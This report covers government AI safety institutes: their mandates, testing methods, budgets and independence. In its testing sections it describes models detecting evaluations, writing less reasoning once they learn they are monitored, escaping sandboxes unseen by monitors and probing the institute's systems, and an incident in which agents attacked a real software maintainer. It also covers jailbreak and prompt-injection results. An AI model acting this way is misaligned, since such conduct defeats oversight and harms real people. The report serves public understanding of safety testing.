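# AI safety institutes: their mandates, their independence, and the argument that they harm competitiveness

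## What is an AI safety institute, and why did governments create them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that mainly tests and studies advanced AI models and advises on their risks. Britain launched the first in November 2023, the United States announced its own in the same week, and Japan, Canada, France, Singapore and others followed. The institutes hire machine-learning researchers and security specialists. Most have no power to give companies orders, and they get access to new models by agreement with the companies that make them, often before public release. They report their findings to ministers, to the companies and sometimes to the public.

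This report uses short names for the British and American institutes because their official names have changed. UK AISI, the British institute, has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The US center is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has had three names, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

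*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had much the same design. Each was part of government, had technical staff at its core, and had a narrow mandate to work on the safety of advanced AI, with no regulatory powers.

The models in question are frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 referred to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", in a passage that Araujo and colleagues quote. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model as newer ones surpass it. Pre-deployment testing means that an outside body tests such a model before the developer releases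 it to customers or the public.

### How an institute differs from its neighbours

A regulator can demand documents, fine a company or stop a release because a legislature has given it those powers by law. The British government said its institute would have none of them. The founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not be responsible for release decisions, that it would not try to certify any system as safe, and that its tests would not be pass-or-fail.

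The institutes rely on voluntary access, which a developer grants by agreement and may refuse or withdraw without breaking a law. The US center signed its first such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

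The exception is the EU AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models. It has a safety unit, evaluates models and represents the EU among the institutes, but it also enforces the EU's AI Act. Araujo and colleagues thought most countries would do better not to copy it, since a small expert body without regulatory duties can move faster and avoid political fights. They also saw a case for combining the two roles, because rules might be technically sounder if the people writing them had tested the models.

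An institute is less clearly distinct from a standards agency. A standards agency publishes common methods and specifications, usually after slow consultation with everyone affected. An institute can supply test methods that later become standards, and the American institute is part of the standards agency. In Britain, as of 2024, a separate AI Standards Hub led by the Alan Turing Institute handled standard-setting.

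A company's own safety team will usually know a model better and earlier than any outsider, but it works for the firm that wants to sell the product. Private evaluators are more independent. By 2023, ARC Evals, a nonprofit later renamed METR, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for signs that they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. But private groups have no right to see state secrets, which matters when testing whether a model helps someone build a chemical weapon, because the tester needs to know which information is dangerous. For this reason, the British government argued that only governments could run evaluations that touch on national security.

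### The gap in 2023

In early 2023, governments had almost nobody who could check what a developer told them about its own model. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the team that became the British institute, said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one frontier AI researcher among roughly 1,500 civil servants when the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June 2023. The researcher was a doctoral student who had paused a PhD to take the job. Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right."

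The taskforce warned that without a neutral third party, AI companies would be "marking their own homework". According to the founding document, most evaluation of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. Competition law and trade secrets also made it hard for companies to share information with one another, and the government thought a public body might act as a go-between.

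These arguments came from people who were asking for money and staff, and ARC Evals did provide some outside checking. But the staffing figure is hard to dismiss, because a department with one specialist could not have judged whether the safety claims of a company or a private evaluator were sound.

### From taskforce to institute

Britain's AI safety institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million. Besides working on safety, the taskforce was meant to find new uses for AI in public services and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained promises of early access to models from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. In September the government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. By then its chair, Ian Hogarth,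 had recruited researchers with more than fifty years of combined experience at the frontier of the field.

Sunak announced the permanent institute on 26 October. On 2 November, the last day of the Bletchley Park summit, the technology secretary told a House of Lords committee that the government would publish the institute's functions that day (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The institute took over the Frontier AI Taskforce's safety research and testing, while the taskforce's industrial work, on public services and national capability, stayed in the department.

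The United States announced its own institute during the same summit. *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023) linked the institute to the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed that week. The institute would evaluate the most advanced models, but most of its listed tasks were closer to NIST's traditional work: standards for safety, security, testing and authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

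The institutes grew at different rates. The British AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers by its third progress report in February 2024 and more than 30 by May. The American institute had about a dozen staff in total that autumn.

Other governments adapted the model. The table follows the comparison by Araujo and colleagues, with some dates from CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, another think-tank study of the same year.

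| Government | Body | Start | Main work in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Testing, research, international coordination |
| United States | AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | November 2023 | Testing, guidance and standards |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Study of evaluation methods, standards; no research and development of its own |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | Regulation, codes of practice, testing |
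| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | June 2022; took on the role in May 2024 | Research |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Announcement in spring 2024 | Testing |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | July 2024 | Research and innovation, testing |

In November 2024, ten governments and government bodies launched the International Network, meant to align their testing methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists its members as those in the table plus Australia, Kenya and South Korea. By early 2025, when *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) appeared, France had also founded INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. All Tech Is Human also includes India, Germany, Brazil and Israel in a second wave.

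The number of institutes therefore depends on what one counts. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, list ten countries besides Britain, but they cite the May 2024 agreement to form the network, and several signatories had no institute at the time. A Chinese AI Safety Network existed by 2024, but Araujo and colleagues found little sign of government involvement in it and left it out.

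### What the institutes do

The British institute's founding document named three functions: evaluating systems, doing research and exchanging information. The American institute put more weight on standards. Araujo and colleagues sorted the work into research, standards and cooperation, and treated testing as part of all three. Together, these lists cover four jobs, which are testing, research, standards and cooperation.

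Testing sets the institutes apart. In April 2024 UK AISI tested a set of publicly available models on hacking, chemistry and biology, built-in safeguards, and the ability to act autonomously. Hogarth reported in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, got past the safeguards. By then the institute had also tested a frontier model before release. Testing doesn't always require the developer's consent. Anyone could download the weights of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the US center assessed in 2026.

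UK AISI's research has included work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case lays out the evidence so that critics can challenge each step. Testing can reveal that a model has a dangerous skill, but failing to find one proves little, and a safety case must address that limitation openly.

The US center provides the clearest example of the guidance function. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on how to measure "uplift", the extent to which a model makes a person, such as an attacker with no training in biology, better at some task. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the agency now uses for advanced AI.) The center published the draft on 24 November 2026 and opened it to public comment until 22 February 2027. The center helps industry write voluntary standards, so companies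 can choose whether to follow this sort of advice.

Institutes in different countries can share test results. Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 to coordinate their testing. Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, UK AISI evaluated the model and the American institute received the results, so Anthropic dealt with only one tester.

### The 2024 picture, two years on

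Much of what Araujo and colleagues described still holds. The institutes are still technical government bodies, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counted more than 100 technical staff in 2026. UK AISI still can't compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri pointed out in November 2026, and changing that would take legislation. A proposed Frontier AI Bill would have made evaluation mandatory, but Parliament had not passed it by early 2026, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

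The narrow focus on safety has changed more. The same paper argues that the British institute dropped civil society's concerns from its scope when it changed "safety" to "security" in its name. That is partly right, since its evaluation priorities in 2023 included biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and neither is among the research areas it now gives as examples. But those examples do include AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society, which are hardly security topics in the narrow sense.

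The American shift went further. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* page describes the center as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The center's duties now include assessing the state of international competition and protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues thought that being part of government probably helped the institutes win access, because companies that refused might face stronger measures. That view now looks even shakier, as they did not consider what would happen if another government objected. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days, when the administration dropped the request. *US reverses course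 on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in the Straits Times, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers. British officials had no legal remedy, because the developers had given access voluntarily.

In 2024, Araujo and colleagues recorded two complaints about the institutes. Some critics feared that the institutes were too close to the companies whose models they needed, and might be too lenient with them. Others, especially American interest groups worried about China, said that a focus on safety would hold back national industry. Since then, the dispute has continued to center on whether an institute can judge freely when it depends on companies for access to models and on politicians for its existence, and whether its work causes a country to lose its lead in AI.

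## What happens when an institute tests a model before release?

A test starts with an agreement between the institute and the developer. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US center in August 2024 cover major new models before and after release, and joint research on how to measure and reduce their risks. Britain's arrangements began with looser promises to Rishi Sunak and now extend beyond the models. The AI Security Institute says it has "privileged access" to how companies develop their systems, which lets its staff support the companies' own safety decisions.

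UK AISI lost and then regained access to new models in September 2026. In October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that evaluations of the latest generation were under way.

### What the developer hands over

In the simplest form of access, testers use the model as paying customers do, sending it text through an interface and reading its replies. This shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, but it is a poor guide to what the model can do, because a refusal can look like a failure and an attacker may later find a way around the refusal.

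Testers also ask for versions of a model with some protections switched off. Many of these protections are filters separate from the model that block dangerous requests, and a developer can disable them for one user. UK AISI had such versions of two OpenAI models for the tests it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A model can still refuse requests after the filters are removed. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to go ahead in 64% of the runs of one British test even with its safeguards off, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Counting those refusals as failures would understate what the model can do.

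Testers learn more if they can read the model's reasoning, the working text that many models write before they act. It can show whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it never tried. Internal documents also help, since outside testers can use a company's own test results to decide where to look.

Institutes usually have little time to test a model because the developer has a launch planned. In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and noted that they had limited time and resources. That caveat applies to most pre-deployment testing, since testers who find nothing may have run out of time.

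### How the tests work

The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) lists the main areas of testing as cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behavior, safeguards, and influence on people. The cyber tests check whether a model can break into computer systems. The biology and chemistry tests check whether it could help someone with little training make a weapon. Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get the model to break its own rules. Autonomy tests check whether the model has abilities that a loss of human control would require, such as evading oversight or copying itself. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems in this way.

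Much of the work is automated. A tester writes a task with an answer that a computer can check and gives the model tools inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). The model then works until it succeeds or reaches its limit on tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In the standard cyber test, a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a piece of data (the "flag") in a system with a known weakness, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. The same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and report a success rate.

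Some answers can't be checked against a known solution. If a model gives a vague reply to a dangerous request, for example, someone has to decide whether it complied. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, the American institute used a second language model as the judge, so the score depends partly on that model's mistakes. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) devotes an appendix to how the institute developed the judge.

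UK AISI runs such tests with Inspect, a free, open-source framework it released in 2024. A test written in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model may attempt them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Testers can swap in another model without rewriting the test, and the software logs each step so others can review what happened. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have taken up the institute's tools. In June 2026 UK AISI released more of the software it had built around Inspect. An outside group can now copy the method, but it can't repeat every British result because the institute keeps some tasks private.

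Automated tasks cover only weaknesses that somebody thought of in advance. In expert red-teaming, skilled people attack the model and change tactics as they go. UK AISI's red-teamers look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, which the UK government described in December 2025 as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Hours of expert work will put off a casual user, but probably not a hostile state. The red-teamers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

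A model's success rate is also hard to interpret without knowing roughly how people would do on the same tasks. The most reliable comparison has people attempt them under the same conditions. In an uplift trial, one group of novices works with the model and another without it. Both methods are slow and expensive, so testers often ask experts how long a task would take a person and use the estimate to measure difficulty. In May 2026, UK AISI estimated how fast the length of the cyber tasks that models can handle was doubling. Its figures were close to those of the evaluation nonprofit METR, whose results for software tasks implied a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. A trend like this can hold despite some error in the individual estimates, as long as they don't become consistently too high or too low as tasks get longer.

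### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes published their first shared results in November 2024, on the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes UK AISI's description of "separate but complementary tests", covering biology, cyber attack, software development and safeguards. The public report gave only American results for biology.

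In one American test, the model had to improve other machine-learning models, with 100% representing the best improvement people had achieved. Claude scored 57% on average, and the best older model in the comparison scored 48%. The American testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks on the model's built-in safeguards and got past them in most cases. Anthropic had released the model on 22 October, four weeks before the results came out, so the model was already in use when the public learned of the weakness.

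The test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the same arrangement, with each institute running its own tasks. On the American set of 40 public cyber challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model solved 35%, a difference of four challenges.

The 2024 reports were valuable mostly because two governments had tested unreleased models from two competing companies and published technical findings that outsiders could criticize. Neither report included a recommendation on whether the developer should release its model.

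### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. UK AISI tested that ability in two stages and described them in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The first stage used capture-the-flag challenges at four levels of difficulty, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". At the two harder levels, the model had five attempts at each task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded on 73% of the expert tasks. No model had completed any of them before April 2025.

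Each challenge tests one skill, though, and a real attack needs many in a row. For the second stage, UK AISI used a "cyber range", a simulated network in which the attacker must move from one machine to the next. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens each, and completed the attack in three of them. It was the first model to do so. On average, it completed 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

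Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the model's true success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. The average of 22 steps is more informative because it reflects how far each attempt got. Both figures also depend on the token budget. The model's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens.

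The model failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the industrial part, so the failure is only weak evidence that such equipment is safe from the model.

UK AISI drew limited conclusions from the successes because The Last Ones had no defenders watching the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

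That conclusion was soon out of date. UK AISI reported that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defense agency. One of them, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route in for the model to find. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

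It is harder to say what these scores mean outside the tests. Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* records the sceptical argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. That is a fair reason not to treat a cyber-range result as a forecast of damage. A model's release depends on safeguards that the testers had switched off, and attackers need time and a motive as well as a capable tool.

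### The American reports on DeepSeek and Kimi

The US center has also tested Chinese models that were already public, which requires no access agreement. Unlike tests before release, these evaluations are meant to compare foreign models with American ones for government and business users.

In September 2025 the center published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The center used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. The American models did better on most of the benchmarks, by the widest margin in software engineering and cyber tasks. One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

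The security results were starker. When testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent had to read, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated what the center classed as misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

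Later that year the center evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It found that Kimi was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. It also asked the model politically sensitive questions in several languages, and found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English.

The method has weaknesses. Outsiders can't check results that rest on private benchmarks. The cost comparison depends on which American model the center chose and on prices that change every few months. The jailbreaking figure applies to the model without added filters, and a business that downloads it can add its own, though many won't. The count of party narratives measures political content, which matters to some buyers but doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

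The center's job includes assessing how American AI compares with its rivals, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the gap between 94% and 8% is too wide for the choice of benchmark to explain. But someone with no stake in the result should measure the smaller differences in capability and cost again.

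### DualChem and NIST's evaluation platform

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can include published benchmarks. A model trained on a benchmark's questions may score well without having the skill being tested, so American agencies have been building tests that they can keep private.

One of these is DualChem, which Scale AI unveiled in October 2026 as the first benchmark from its partnership with the US center. The partnership began in February 2025 under a research agreement of the kind federal agencies use to work with companies. Scale asked which national security topic to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

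DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and carrying out syntheses. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that either a chemist with a good reason or a poisoner might ask them, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used plainly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

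The models' handling of risk was more worrying. They often recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to help when the balance went the other way, but they found no such pattern.

DualChem is a cheaper but weaker substitute for an uplift trial. It scores the model's written answers, and a correct answer about a synthesis doesn't show that a novice could carry it out. Scale also has a commercial interest in the approach because it sells testing services, and FedScoop quotes Scale's head of policy offering to build more benchmarks in "any domains that they care about".

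In July 2026, NIST introduced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. In August, the White House finalized a separate, voluntary framework for testing American models' hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

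### When a model suspects a test

Even if the questions are secret, a model may detect that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test gives little evidence of how it will behave in use. It could also hide a skill by failing on purpose.

UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote down much less of their reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

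The 96% figure counts every run in which the model raised the possibility that it was being tested, even if it then carried on exactly as before. Anthropic uses a stricter measure for its own tests, counting only cases where signs inside the model link its awareness of a test to a real choice it makes. That share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, nobody can say how far to discount a good result.

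The same British work tested whether a monitor that saw only a model's actions, not its reasoning, could catch the model breaking out of a sandbox. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Counting the runs in which it refused, undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

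Models also cheat on tests, which distorts the scores in the other direction. UK AISI built an automated monitor to catch cheating, and treats the number of cases it finds as a minimum. In one case, the institute had set up a cyber task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt did no damage but set off a security alert.

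### The July 2026 incident

A more serious case came on 28 July 2026, when UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the institute's research systems during a routine cyber test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, AI agents had taken harmful action on the internet against real people and organizations. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

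The test was a capture-the-flag challenge that UK AISI had run 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond its task. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI (2026) later said that no real-world harm had resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. The company points out that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and that the safeguards on Anthropic's generally released models were off. Both points are true, and the institute has not disputed them, but they only explain why the model could reach real people, not why it attacked them.

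UK AISI's researchers looked into that by rebuilding the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

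Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behavior in a sandbox as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A developer might be tempted to dismiss such behavior because the model knew it was in a sandbox, but in July the model reasoned along those lines when the people involved were real.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluation work, with tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The limits on internet access have a drawback, because a model that can't reach the internet may look less capable than it is. UK AISI had allowed access because real attackers have it.

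### What a bad result can lead to

After a test, the institute reports to the developer, which largely decides what happens next. Most often, the developer fixes the problem, for example by retraining the model or adding a filter, and the institute can then try to break the new version. UK AISI's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the annual report of the institute's parent department. That is the government's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed or would have found themselves.

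The institute tells the public less than it tells the developer, because publishing a working jailbreak or the details of a biology test would help people who want to cause harm, and because companies have trade secrets to protect. Sometimes it also withholds the developer's name. Its December 2026 monitoring results include a model called DERWENT, which escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 32% of the attempts it carried out, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute did not disclose who made the model.

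A developer may also limit or delay a release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it made that decision itself. UK AISI's results let outsiders check whether the company's alarm was justified. If Anthropic had chosen to sell the model to everyone, the institute could not have stopped it.

The government can act on a bad result in other ways. UK AISI ended its Mythos Preview report by advising organizations on security updates, access controls and logging, since other models with the same abilities were likely to follow. The government can also prepare its own systems. By October 2026, two government pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities, and the Cabinet Office was considering new rules on reporting AI incidents. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only appeal to companies not to "release the system" if they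 could not adequately control the risks.

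## What powers, budgets and places in government do the institutes have?

Kanishka Narayan could only appeal to companies because the institute he oversees has no legal power over them. Nearly all its foreign counterparts also lack such power. The institutes differ much more in budget and place in government. Britain gives its institute about £66 million a year and runs it from the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The United States gives about $10 million to a small unit in a standards agency. France and India have linked existing organizations instead of creating a new one.

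The British and American entries in the table describe late 2026 unless marked with another date. Most of the others give the terms on which governments set up their institutes, so the budgets listed are what those governments committed at the start.

| Country | Institute | Parent body | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office, since July 2026 | Ministerial decision | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026; over 100 technical staff | None |
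| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Departmental decision, under NIST's general powers | $10 million a year; about a dozen staff in autumn 2024 | None |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, with a council of ministries | Government decision, 2024 | Funding through the agency; about 30 staff in late 2025 | None |
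| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | About 30 staff planned at launch in November 2024 | None of its own; the ministry can demand documents |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | S$50 million for the whole center from 2022 | None |
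| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision, 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None |
| France | INESIA | The prime minister's defense and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government decision, 2025; no separate legal entity | Staff and money of its member bodies | None |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, 2025 | About 205 million rupees for all the mission's safety work | None |
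| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision, 2025 | A$29.9 million at launch | None |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | AI Act | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Yes |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of universities, laboratories and state institutes, formed in 2025 | No statute | Resources of its members | None |

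### Britain: a unit inside a ministry

UK AISI is a directorate, an ordinary subdivision of a government department. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described it that way in June 2025, when it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate has no legal existence apart from its department. Its staff are civil servants, and its directors answer to a minister. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) named two parts of the department as functionally independent, the Government Office for Science and a committee on regulatory reform, but did not name the institute.

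Members of Parliament have asked more than once whether the institute will get legal powers. In July 2025 Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, neither promised nor ruled them out, replying that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems "at the point of use". A medical regulator, for example, would deal with AI in hospitals. This approach is a poor fit for the companies whose models UK AISI tests, because they build general models that other businesses then put to thousands of uses. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 about binding regulatory functions, the government described the institute's research into serious risks.

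Narayan repeated the point-of-use position in April 2026, when asked about compulsory safety assessments for AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He wrote that the institute's role was to "build an evidence base" for government decisions, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In June a minister told the Lords that developers respected the institute, and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Its technical reputation probably does help, since a company gains little from testers who can't find its model's faults. But its reputation did not keep access open in September, when the White House objected.

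### The end of DSIT

On 22 July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just become prime minister, broke up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), science and innovation went to a renamed business department, while online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy, the use of AI in public services, and UK AISI.

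Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Unlike the 2023 taskforce that became UK AISI, it directs the government's whole AI strategy, including growth and public service reform. The fact sheet explains the institute's move in the same terms, as part of a "step change" in how the civil service adopts AI, and doesn't mention testing or security as a reason.

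The new arrangement puts UK AISI closer to the prime minister, which should help if a test result calls for a quick response from several departments. The institute and the taskforce also share a senior figure, Jade Leung, who was previously both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

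*House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that, after the breakup of DSIT, peers used an urgent question to press the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) says that Burnham "scattered" responsibility for technology policy, and that experts disagreed about whether this was wise. The change matters less for UK AISI than for most of DSIT, because AI strategy moved with it to the Cabinet Office. However, UK AISI now shares a minister, Narayan, with the business department.

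The formal change was quick, but at the end of November the web page carrying de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the institute's directors. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led it as interim director earlier in the year.

A House of Commons committee has also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute, from which it wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and work. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), a letter of 7 September, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date during a parliamentary recess. The letter doesn't mention the reorganization, which had begun in the same weeks and may explain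 some of the delay.

### What Britain pays

By mid-2026, the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million per financial year. That figure excludes its priority access to public supercomputers in a program worth more than £1.5 billion. An institute in a poorer ministry would have to rent that computing power.

Its longer-term money comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. The institute's share of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan was £240 million, according to Civil Service World. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. Split evenly over those years, the £240 million would give the institute £60 million a year, slightly less than the £66 million it was already receiving. Until October 2026, then, the institute could plan ahead but had little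 prospect of growing.

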